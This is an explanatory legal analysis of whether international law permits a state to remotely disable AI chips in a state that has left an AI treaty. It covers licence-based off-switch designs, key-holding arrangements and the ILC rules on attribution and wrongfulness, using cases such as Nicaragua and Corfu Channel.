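# Legality under international law of remotely disabling another state's AI chips

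## How AI chips can be disabled from abroad, and the legal tests that apply

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are the specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Data centres around the world use them by the thousand, but very few firms design and make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names NVIDIA for chip design and TSMC for manufacturing, and places most of the supply chain in countries allied with the United States. A frontier model requires a great many chips, and inspectors can find and count chips, unlike algorithms. That is why people who want to control AI development often focus on hardware. Some of them propose chips that stop running unless someone, possibly in another country, keeps authorizing them. The parties to an AI treaty could then enforce its limits remotely.

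Treaties usually let their members leave, but no court has ruled on whether international law allows a remaining member to disable AI chips on the territory of a state that has left. Any answer has to come from rules that states and judges developed for other things, such as embargoes, mined harbours and hacked networks.

The *disabling state*, or State A, stops the chips, or causes someone else to stop them, from outside the territory where they are located. The *withdrawing state*, or State B, has left the treaty and has the chips on its territory. The *vendor* is the private company that made or sold the chips and has the technical means to authorize or stop them. A *licence* is a cryptographic authorization without which a chip stops or slows down. An export licence, by contrast, is a government permit to sell goods abroad.

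### Three designs for an off-switch

The simplest design is a licence that expires. The authorizer holds a secret signing key, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not forge them. When the chip's operator requests a licence, the authorizer applies its rules and, if it approves, signs a short message that identifies the chip and sets a limit, either a date or a quantity of computation. The chip verifies the signature and runs until it reaches the limit, after which it needs a new licence. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing because the chip needs no standing connection to the authorizer. They treat it as an option for a future in which the risks warrant it, and they list tamper-resistance against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the unsolved engineering problems.

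A firmware off-switch puts a licence check into the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. Many modern processors load only firmware that carries the vendor's signature. The vendor can therefore write a version that prevents the chip from running at full speed without a valid licence, and can block the owner from going back to an older version. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes an earlier proposal for such a switch and calls it the fastest route to a hardware-backed switch, since it relies on security hardware that chips already contain. However, an attacker with physical access has only a single point to break. For chips already in the field, the owner also has to install the new firmware. An operator in State B has no reason to do so once State B has decided to leave, so the switch has to be installed while the states are still cooperating.

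Petrie's own design answers the single-point problem by repetition. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip, and every block would need its own fresh authorization:

1. The block generates a random number that it has almost certainly never produced before (a *nonce*), and the chip sends it to the authorizer, probably by way of the chip's owner.
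2. The authorizer signs a licence for that one number and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its stored usage allowance.
4. Every authorized operation takes one unit off the allowance. At zero, the block halts the piece of logic that it controls.

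The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip powers on, so a restarted chip needs a new licence. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data packets. If a few blocks stop their operations, the whole computation comes out wrong, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. With 128-bit nonces, he estimates the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence at about 10⁻²⁵.

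This design exists only on paper, and Petrie means it mainly to stop a clandestine project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He describes a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them as the ambitious case. State B would be that case, with its own engineers and no need to hide, so a shutdown might not last for years.

Petrie calls each block a deadman's switch and explains that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection. The authorizer therefore stops a chip by doing nothing, which matters a great deal for the law. The authorizer also cannot easily take back a licence, because the basic design has no way to subtract it once a block has added it to its allowance. Cancelling a valid licence, or halting a chip in the middle of its work, requires another channel into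 the chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could have a channel for disabling AI chips remotely. The design seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors all data entering and leaving the chip and can enforce a set of rules. The guarantee processor would have to install a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, or it would block the chip. Whoever controls the updates could change the rules or shorten the interval. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes its secrets, and its designers could add a response that permanently ruins the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep that response on a separate circuit so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

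### Who could hold the keys

Petrie does not specify who the authorizer would be but mentions two candidates, domestic regulators and the countries in an international agreement. The vendor is the obvious third candidate because it already signs the firmware. An international body could also hold its own key.

Several states could jointly hold the power to disable chips. Petrie recommends requiring a quorum of independent parties to use the signing key, mainly to protect against theft. Petrie and colleagues apply the idea to diplomacy, where a quorum of states would set the rules and large training runs would need several states' approval. The size of the quorum determines how much power each state has over the others. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* key-holders, the chips stop when more than *n* − *k* refuse. With five key-holders, stopping the chips takes three refusals if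 the threshold is three, but a single government can stop every other member's chips if the threshold is five.

The most explicit link between these devices and treaty exit comes from a draft international agreement on superintelligence, published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. The notes to its withdrawal article include the idea of mutual kill switches, which would let the parties stop one another's chips, and of licences that several parties must issue together. A state could still withdraw, but it would lose the use of chips that depend on the others' consent. The draft also places obligations on a withdrawing state and has a separate article on protective actions. No state has adopted it, and these devices are listed in the notes as options for negotiators.

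Shared keys also make it possible to disable every chip permanently by destroying all the signing keys, which Petrie lists among the attacks on his system. For the owner of a chip in State B, the result is the same whether a government destroys its keys or sends a self-destruct command.

### What exists, and what US law would require

As far as public documents show, all three designs remain proposals for AI accelerators. NVIDIA, the leading designer of these chips, denies having built anything of the sort. Its August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, says that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the post came from David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, and followed a summons from the Chinese regulator over alleged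 security risks in its chips. NVIDIA was vouching for its own product while a large market was at stake, and its statement covers the chips of 2025, not future ones.

NVIDIA argues against kill switches on the grounds that any built-in control gives attackers a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Putting thousands of blocks on each chip and requiring a quorum for the keys partly answers this objection, but does less to address the worry that the keys themselves become a target. NVIDIA objects mainly, though, to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. A licence scheme written into a treaty would at least be public, and whether consent to it would survive withdrawal from the treaty is a legal question.

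In 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that shows customers where their chips are. The customer installs a small program that streams data on the chips' condition to a cloud service outside the data centre. NVIDIA described the program as read-only and unable to change how a chip is configured or runs. In May 2026, it made the service generally available, with an open-source agent that customers can audit and firmware integrity checks (NVIDIA, 2026). On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits. By then the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

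Within about a year, and under heavy political pressure, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool went from being voluntary to being required for some foreign customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports the announcement alongside new US rules that require export licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped to get sales approved. By NVIDIA's description, the tool sends information to the vendor but receives no commands, so State A could use it to locate the chips but not to disable them.

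The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make something like this compulsory. The version senators introduced in May 2025 included a duty to report chips that turn up in the wrong place, reach the wrong user or show signs of tampering. A House committee approved its own version 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). An amendment text dated 28 June (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the Secretary one year from enactment to require that exported chips carry a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

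On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the Act needed, had agreed to include it in the final package. Congress had not yet released or voted on the final text. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the changes were minimal, and she described the core requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. On that evidence, the Act would not require any means of disabling a chip. The 2025 bill did order a study of "secondary requirements" for chip security, which could lead to a stronger mechanism later. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had objected that even tracking was untested and possibly infeasible.

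### How international law decides whether a state has done wrong

A shutdown that complies with US law, or with the vendor's contract, can still break international law. The framework for deciding this is the ILC Articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them as law.

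Under Article 1 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts. Under Article 2, conduct is wrongful if it is *attributable* to the state, meaning that the law treats it as the state's own, and it *breaches* an international obligation that the state owes. Under Article 12, a breach occurs whenever the conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires, whether the obligation comes from a treaty, custom or another source. Intent to harm is not generally required, although particular rules may require it. An omission can also be wrongful, but only if the state had a duty to act. A measure that breaches no obligation is a *retorsion*, an unfriendly act that needs no legal justification.

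If there is a breach, the state may still have an excuse, which lawyers call a *circumstance precluding wrongfulness*. Articles 20 to 25 list six:

| Article | Excuse | How it could arise in a chip shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Consent | State B agreed to the switch, and its agreement still holds |
| 21 | Self-defence | State A is responding to an armed attack |
| 22 | Countermeasures | State A breaks a rule to make State B stop breaking one |
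| 23 | Force majeure | An earthquake destroys the licence servers |
| 24 | Distress | An official has no other reasonable way to save lives in his or her care |
| 25 | Necessity | State A has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril |

Force majeure and distress have little bearing on a deliberate shutdown. Force majeure requires an event beyond the state's control that makes performance materially impossible, and distress usually involves a pilot who lands without permission in an emergency. States would argue over the other four excuses. Under Article 26, no excuse covers the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule states may never depart from, such as the ban on aggression. Under Article 27, an excuse lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it, and the state relying on it may still have to compensate for material loss.

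If State A has no excuse, it must end the wrongful conduct and make full reparation, by restoring the earlier situation where it can and paying compensation for damage where it cannot. It can have paused chips running again within the hour, but it can only replace destroyed chips or pay compensation for them.

### The facts of *Nicaragua v. United States*

Much of the law on pressure between states comes from one judgment, and several of its holdings are relevant to disabling chips. In July 1979 the Sandinista movement overthrew the Nicaraguan dictator Anastasio Somoza. The United States gave the new government aid until 1981, when it cut the aid off, accusing Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador. From that year it supported the *contras*, armed groups fighting the Sandinistas, with money, weapons, training and intelligence.

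The United States also acted more directly. In early 1984, people paid and instructed by a US agency laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports, without any public warning to shipping. Others attacked oil installations and a naval base with US planning and support. The United States also cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90% in 1983 and imposed a general trade embargo in May 1985.

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, in April 1984. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, lost, and took no part in the rest of the case. As far as the court could tell, its defence was collective self-defence on behalf of El Salvador and other neighbours of Nicaragua. A US reservation kept the court from applying the UN Charter directly, so the judges decided most of the case on customary law, which is why lawyers rely on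 the judgment in disputes between other states. On 27 June 1986 the court rejected the self-defence argument and found the United States in breach of several obligations. It assessed the US funding of the contras, the mining of Nicaraguan harbours and the trade embargo separately, under different rules. A shutdown of chips likewise needs to be tested separately under each rule that may apply.

### A running example

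In a hypothetical case, State B leaves an AI treaty after giving 12 months' notice. It has 100,000 accelerators on its territory, about the number that O'Gara and colleagues give for one frontier developer's training hardware. The chips run on 30-day licences that a vendor in State A issues. A company of State B owns 60,000 of them, and a company of State C, a third state, owns the other 40,000. State A wants to stop the chips and has four ways to do so.

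| Variant | What State A does, or has the vendor do | What happens to the chips | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lapse | Issues no new licences | Each runs to the end of its current licence, then stops | A new licence |
| 2. Revocation | Cancels licences that are still valid | Each stops when it registers the cancellation | A new licence |
| 3. Reversible disablement | Sends a command that halts the chips | They stop at once | A second command |
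| 4. Permanent disablement | Sends a command that destroys a necessary part | They never run again | None; the owners must buy new chips |

If the expiry dates are spread evenly, a lapse stops about 3,300 chips a day and all 100,000 within 30 days. State B's operators can foresee this and move their most important work to the chips with the longest time left. Revocation and the two forms of disablement leave them no time to do so.

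The published designs support some of the four variants better than others. Petrie's security blocks support only a lapse. Revocation and reversible disablement need a live channel, which firmware or a guarantee processor could provide. Petrie and colleagues deliberately designed their blocks to prevent permanent disablement on command. State A could still come close to it by letting the licences lapse and destroying the keys, so the line between refusing to help and causing lasting damage is less clear in practice than in the table.

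## When a chip company's shutdown counts as an act of state

In the running example, a private vendor issues the 30-day licences, so if the chips stop, a company will have stopped them. Most rules on force, intervention and trade bind states, not companies. State B therefore has to show that the shutdown, or conduct that led to it, is attributable to State A.

A state is not normally responsible for what private companies do, even when they are based on its territory and depend on its contracts. It is responsible for the conduct of its organs, which under Article 4 of the ILC Articles include parliaments, ministries, courts, armies and local authorities. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when these organs exceed their powers. A private company's conduct can be attributed to the state under three other articles.

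### From a private company to the state

Article 5 applies when a state's law empowers a company to exercise governmental authority and the company acts in that capacity. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the examples of private security firms that guard prisoners and airlines that exercise immigration powers. It does not define "governmental", but it lists relevant factors, including what the powers are, how the state conferred them, what they are for, and how far the company answers to the government for using them. If State A's parliament implemented the AI treaty with a statute that made the vendor the licensing authority, bound to apply the treaty's rules, the vendor would be doing a regulator's job. Its refusal to sign a licence would then count as State A's refusal, even if it misread the rules. A statute that only required vendors to build licence checks into their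 chips would not delegate governmental authority, just as a safety standard delegates none to carmakers.

Article 8 covers a company that in fact acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, as explained in *Scenario 05* of the online guide to international cyber law from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Instructions require the company to be subordinate to the state when the state decides on the act, usually as a kind of auxiliary. Direction implies a continuing relationship, not a single instruction with no follow-up. Control means that the state determines how the particular operation runs. Shared political aims do not meet any of these tests, so a vendor that disables chips only because it shares State A's opposition to State B's withdrawal is acting for itself.

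Under Article 11, a state can also take on private conduct afterwards, "if and to the extent that" it acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. The classic case is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ did not attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran, although it found that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. It treated the occupation as an act of the Iranian state from the point when Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided to maintain it. Praise alone does not amount to adoption, so if State A's president congratulated a vendor that had cut off State B on its own initiative, State A would not yet be responsible. If she announced that the chips would stay off until State B rejoined the treaty, and had the means to keep them off, she would have adopted the shutdown.

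### How much control is enough

Two international courts have disagreed about what "control" means in Article 8. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found that the United States had helped the contras choose their targets, but declined to attribute their abuses of civilians to it. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had *effective control* of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court did attribute the mining of the harbours to the United States, because a US agency had paid and instructed the men specifically to lay the mines.

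The UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia rejected this test in 1999, in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on Belgrade's relationship with the Bosnian Serb army. The judges held that *overall control* was enough. The state had to equip, finance, train or otherwise support the group, and also help to organize, coordinate or plan its operations, but it did not have to direct each one. The judges applied this standard only to organized groups, and still required specific instructions or later approval for individuals and loose groups.

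In 2007 the ICJ ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The case centred on Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. The court held that Article 8 reflects customary law and that a state must have given instructions, or exercised effective control, for each operation in which the violations occurred. It rejected the overall control test, which it said stretched the connection between a state and the conduct almost to breaking point, though the test might still be suitable for deciding whether a war is international. The court found Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, but not for committing it.

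Effective control therefore governs attribution, and it has support beyond the ICJ. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have expressly followed the test for cyber operations, according to the CCDCOE, while the International Committee of the Red Cross prefers overall control. Rezaei and Fazaeli (2025), in *The Standard of State Control in Attributing the Conduct of Non-State Actors*, find that the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which has decided disputes arising from the 1979 revolution, also requires instructions, direction or effective control.

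The choice of test would matter a good deal for a chip vendor. The overall-control test was made for armed groups. If a court applied it to companies, subsidies, defence contracts and joint planning of export policy might make many of the vendor's decisions attributable to the state. The effective-control test is much narrower. On the CCDCOE's reading, the state must be able to control how an operation begins, proceeds and ends. In the running example, State B would need evidence that State A picked the date, chose which of the 100,000 chips to stop, and could have them restarted.

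### The order is itself an act of state

Much of this analysis is unnecessary if State A has ordered the shutdown. A ministry is an organ of the state, so its order to a vendor to stop the chips is State A's conduct under Article 4, whatever the status of the vendor's own act. The US embargo on Nicaragua is an example. The American traders who stopped shipping goods were private businesses, but the ICJ did not need to ask whether they were acting for the state, because the US government had declared the embargo. The court found that the embargo broke a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries.

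Whether the order is enough depends on the obligation that State B invokes. If State A has promised not to restrict trade in chips or related services, the order alone can break the promise. If the rule protects State B against interference with machines on its territory, an order delivered within State A has not yet affected any machine. State B must then attribute the vendor's command to State A under Article 8, or argue that ordering the interference is equivalent to carrying it out. Attribution is fairly easy if State A orders the vendor to stop 100,000 listed chips tonight, because that is an instruction in the ordinary sense and the vendor simply executes it. It is harder if State A issues a general ban on dealings with State B and leaves the vendor to work out what to switch off. No court has decided where the line falls for technology vendors. Attribution also does not settle whether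 the shutdown breaches an obligation.

### A binding order: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest recent example involves AI models rather than chips. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the company's account, as described in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

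The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the most likely basis is a power to inform a company privately that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Commerce has regularly used such "is informed" letters to restrict exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, and HSF Kramer notes that NVIDIA received them in 2025. A government that wanted a chip vendor to cut off State B could use the same kind of letter, although a rule about exporting goods may not cover licences for chips already abroad.

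Attribution is easy here because the Commerce Department is an organ of the United States. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive went beyond every statute that could support it. Even if Legion is right, the directive would still be attributable to the United States under international law, because Article 7 attributes an organ's conduct to the state even when the organ had no authority for it.

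The United States could also have argued that the complete shutdown was Anthropic's own choice. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a government letter that required an export licence for service to any "foreign person", and says that Anthropic itself concluded that compliance meant a complete shutdown. The argument is weak for foreign users. The company had no export licence and 90 minutes to comply, so it could obey only by cutting them off. Its own choice explains why Americans lost access too, but that loss hardly matters for state responsibility because a foreign state has no claim on behalf of Americans.

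The episode is a useful precedent for whether a chip shutdown is attributable to a state, but much less useful for whether the shutdown breaches international law. The models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and the company withheld a service without interfering with anyone else's machines. In a chip shutdown, State A's vendor would disable hardware owned by companies in States B and C.

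### An informal request

According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein relays, the administration asked Anthropic before the letter to fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The refusal is good evidence that the government did not control the company at the time. If Anthropic had agreed to withdraw the model, Washington could have described the withdrawal as a business decision, and a foreign state would have had trouble proving otherwise.

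Instructions need not be legally binding under Article 8. The test is whether the company was in fact subordinate to the state, and a request can carry a threat. Later in June, according to reports cited by HSF Kramer, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organizations. The firm doubts how voluntary such cooperation can be when companies know the alternative is sudden export controls. A chip vendor that had watched Anthropic lose its two best models for 18 days would interpret even a polite call from the same department with that risk in mind. Still, if wanting to keep a regulator happy amounted to subordination, much of the economy would be acting for the state. State B would need something more specific, such as a stated consequence for refusing, or officials who settled the details of the shutdown and followed up on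 it.

Trade law offers State B a more promising analogy. In the late 1980s, Japan's trade ministry asked its semiconductor makers not to export below cost, though no law compelled them to comply. The European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and a panel ruled in 1988 that the requests, together with the ministry's monitoring, were a government restriction on exports. The panel asked whether the firms had sufficient incentives to comply and whether the arrangement essentially depended on government action. It treated the request itself as the state's act, as it would an order, although it was deciding what counts as a government measure under GATT, not applying Article 8.

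### A vendor that goes further than the law requires

Companies facing heavy penalties often cut off more customers than they have to, which lawyers call *over-compliance*. This may have happened to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. On 6 February 2025, President Trump issued an executive order under which the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped the account and told reporters that its actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC". His quoted words concern services to the court, so they do not quite settle what happened to Khan's account.

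The sanctions forbid Americans to provide financial, material or technological services to the people listed. A violation can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of a million dollars, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), an article from the news site Justice Info. The legal result depends on which version of the facts is right:

- If the ban covered Khan's account and Microsoft cut it off for that reason, the loss follows from the executive order, which is an act of the United States.
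- If the ban covered Khan personally but left the court's own accounts alone, and Microsoft closed one of those to be safe, nobody instructed the company to do the extra part. Article 8 does not reach it.
- If Smith's account is complete, there was no cutoff to attribute. The sanctions remain an act of the United States all the same.

The second version is harder because vague rules predictably lead to over-compliance. Zoé Paris of the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of civil society groups, told Justice Info that its members ask themselves daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, argued that the sanctions on the court are partly meant to sow uncertainty and panic within it. If he is right, a government can use a narrowly worded ban to bring about a wide cutoff.

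International law handles a vendor's overreaction to a state's ban better through causation than through attribution. Under Article 31 of the ILC Articles, a state must make good the injury its wrongful act caused, and a foreseeable overreaction could be part of that injury. But State B must first establish a wrongful act, so if State A's ban is lawful, the vendor's overreaction gives State B no claim against State A. Suppose State A forbids dealings with the company in State B that owns 60,000 of the chips, and the vendor also disables the 40,000 that belong to a company of State C. State C would have to show that the ban itself breached an obligation owed to State C.

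Governments have dealt with over-compliance mainly by talking to the companies. The Dutch government, which hosts the ICC, told parliament in December 2025 that it was in contact with service providers to prevent it. Microsoft raised similar questions in 2025 when it suspended services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy after EU sanctions. But in April 2025, Microsoft had pledged to contest, in court if necessary, any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe (quoted in Ortiz Freuler, 2025, *'Kill Switch Shield' and the Recurring Erosion of Trust in US Tech*). If a vendor fought such an order and lost, attribution would be simpler, because a judgment upholding the order is also an act of a state organ.

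### A vendor that relies on its own contract

A vendor may also disable the chips under its contract, for instance because the customer has not paid or has tampered with the licence checks. This is private conduct, and State B's companies would have to sue under the contract. But State A's law might require the clause, for example through a regulation that every chip contract must end when the customer's country leaves the AI treaty. A vendor enforcing that clause would be carrying out the regulation, and State B could challenge the regulation as it could an order to disable the chips.

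State A might also have duties of its own concerning what private companies do, as Serbia did over Srebrenica. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Ending a service under a valid contract is far less serious than laying mines, so this duty would probably help State B only if the vendor had done something much worse, such as destroying the chips.

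State B may be unable to tell a contractual cutoff from a secret order, because in both cases the next licence does not arrive. An "is informed" letter is private, and the vendor may have reasons not to disclose it. State B does not have to publish its evidence before accusing State A. But according to the CCDCOE, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state commits a wrongful act itself, even if its mistake was reasonable.

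### Several states holding the keys

If governments hold the signing keys themselves, no vendor's conduct needs to be attributed to a state, because each government's refusal to sign is the conduct of its own organ. The same conduct may also be attributable to several states at once, according to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), but each state is responsible only for its own conduct and its own obligations. If one key-holder's refusal breaks a trade agreement with State B, and another key-holder owes State B no such obligation, only the first has acted unlawfully by refusing.

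If a licence needs three signatures out of five and all five key-holders refuse, each can say that the chips would have stopped even if it had signed. Article 47 weakens this excuse by letting State B invoke the responsibility of each state responsible for the same wrongful act, though State B cannot collect more in total than it lost. This rule fits a joint decision to shut State B out. If the five refuse separately, for reasons of their own, the Commission's commentary treats them as separate wrongdoers who contributed to the same damage. In *Corfu Channel*, for example, Albania had to pay for the damage to British warships because it had failed to warn them of the mines, although the court did not find that Albania had laid them. If a licence needs all five signatures and only one state refuses, State B need only pursue that state.

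Other states might help without holding a key, by running the servers that carry cancellations or by telling State A where the chips are. Under Article 16, a state that knowingly assists a wrongful act is responsible for its assistance, provided the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. A helper that is not bound by the trade agreement State A is breaking is therefore not responsible under Article 16 for helping to break it. According to the United Nations text of the commentary, an assisting state is responsible only to the extent of its help, whereas under Article 17 a state that directs and controls another's wrongful act is responsible for the act itself. If State A's officials ran a smaller ally's licensing office and decided when it refused to sign, Article 17 would make State A responsible for the refusals.

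### An international body holding the keys

A treaty could instead give the only key to an international agency. The 2001 Articles do not govern the responsibility of international organizations. The International Law Commission covered that in a parallel set, *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011), which also applies to states that act in connection with them. The Commission acknowledged that much of the 2011 set rests on limited practice, so it carries less authority than the rules for states.

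Under these Articles, an organization must have a legal personality separate from its members'. If a standing committee of governments lacks one, its members are responsible for the decisions they take through it. If the agency does have its own personality, the conduct of its organs and agents counts as its own, including that of the technician who lets State B's licences lapse. To be responsible, the agency must also have breached an obligation that binds it. It would rarely be a party to trade or investment treaties, so State B would have to rely mostly on custom and the agency's founding treaty.

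Membership alone does not make State A responsible for the agency's acts, and voting in accordance with the agency's rules does not by itself count as assisting a wrongful act. State B would have better prospects under Article 61, on circumvention. It makes a member responsible for exploiting the agency's powers to avoid one of its own obligations, by causing the agency to do what the member could not lawfully do itself. According to the commentary, this requires an intention to avoid the obligation, so State B would need evidence of why State A pushed for the shutdown, not just how it voted. Under Article 62, a member can also be responsible if it has accepted responsibility for the act or led the injured party to rely on its responsibility. An AI treaty could include that acceptance.

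These ways of holding member states responsible matter in practice because only states can be parties to contentious cases before the ICJ. State B could not sue the agency there. It would have to sue State A, establish a basis for the court's jurisdiction, and prove that State A was behind the agency's decision.

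## Letting a licence lapse, revoking it and disabling a chip

If State A stops the chips by letting their licences run out, it can claim that it has only stopped granting a benefit to which State B had no right. If this is right, the shutdown is a retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, and State A needs no justification under the ILC Articles. This matters if State B has left a treaty on proper notice, because leaving that way is lawful and State A can take countermeasures only if State B has first acted unlawfully.

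The International Law Commission's commentary on countermeasures lists limits on diplomatic relations, embargoes of various kinds and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples of retorsion. The state's motives make no difference, so State A could openly admit that it wanted to punish State B. But a measure is a retorsion only if it breaches none of State A's obligations to State B, so all of those obligations must be checked first.

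### The argument that a lapse needs no excuse

State A's best authority is a sentence in the *Nicaragua* judgment. The International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or some other specific legal obligation requires it to. The argument then runs as follows:

1. State A has no general duty to trade with State B.
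2. Issuing licences is a form of trade, and letting them expire simply ends it.
3. No treaty or other specific obligation requires State A to keep issuing them.
4. A lapse therefore breaches nothing.

Under settled international law, states have no general duty to trade, although State B could still argue that the cutoff coerces it. The other two premises are open to challenge.

### Whether a lapse is an omission

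State A will want to describe a lapse as an omission, which is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act. State B can reply that the lapse was more than a failure to act, because State A's conduct began long before the last licence ran out. State A may have required vendors to build chips that stop by default, and it then chose when to let them stop. The International Law Commission leaves room for this reply, because its definition of a wrongful act includes several actions and omissions that are wrongful when taken together.

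The bomb is a poor comparison, though, because its victim was safe until it arrived, whereas State B's operators bought chips that had never run without a licence.

Whether State A may let a chip's licence lapse depends mainly on whether it had a duty to renew the licence, rather than on whether the lapse counts as an act or an omission. English judges took a similar approach in 1993, when doctors asked whether they could stop tube-feeding Tony Bland, a patient who had permanently lost consciousness. The House of Lords classed stopping as an omission, but the doctors were free to stop only because they no longer had a duty to continue. A ministry's order that forbids a vendor to renew licences is plainly an act, as the US embargo on Nicaragua was, but the ICJ still needed a treaty before it could find the embargo unlawful.

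The distinction does matter for rules that forbid interference with things on another state's territory. A refusal to sign a licence happens entirely in State A, so it is hard to describe as interference in State B.

### Chips that the owner has bought outright

An embargo normally stops future sales without switching off machines that the other country has already bought. The comparison with *Nicaragua* is weakest here, since the owners in State B have paid for the chips in full. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra objects that temporary licences would let a hardware provider or a third party decide how a buyer uses a chip. She places these licences in a longer-running dispute over whether sellers may restrict products after the sale.

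State A can answer that many machines depend on their makers after the sale. Iran kept its American F-14 fighter jets after the 1979 revolution but lost the supply of American spare parts. An expiring licence affects a chip in the same way, but much faster and more completely.

The ICJ has once ordered a state to allow this kind of support. In October 2018, in a case Iran brought under a 1955 friendship treaty, it told the United States to remove obstacles to exporting the spare parts, maintenance and repairs that civil aircraft needed to fly safely. The order was provisional, rested on the treaty and was meant to protect passengers' lives. That same day, the United States gave notice that it was ending the treaty. Ownership alone therefore gives State B no right to renewal, although it strengthens the owners' claims for compensation.

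### Promises and habits of renewal

A promise to renew a licence can create a duty under international law to renew it, depending on who made the promise. A vendor that promised renewal in a sales contract breaches that contract if it lets the licence lapse. Even a state that breaks its own contract does not automatically breach international law. If State A promised renewal in a treaty that is still in force, letting the licence lapse breaches the treaty, even if the lapse is only an omission.

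State A could also bind itself by a public statement. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the ICJ held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had announced this publicly and intended to be bound. If State A's president declared that every chip sold before a certain date would be licensed for life, whatever happened to the AI treaty, State B could rely on that declaration. A vendor's marketing would not bind State A in this way.

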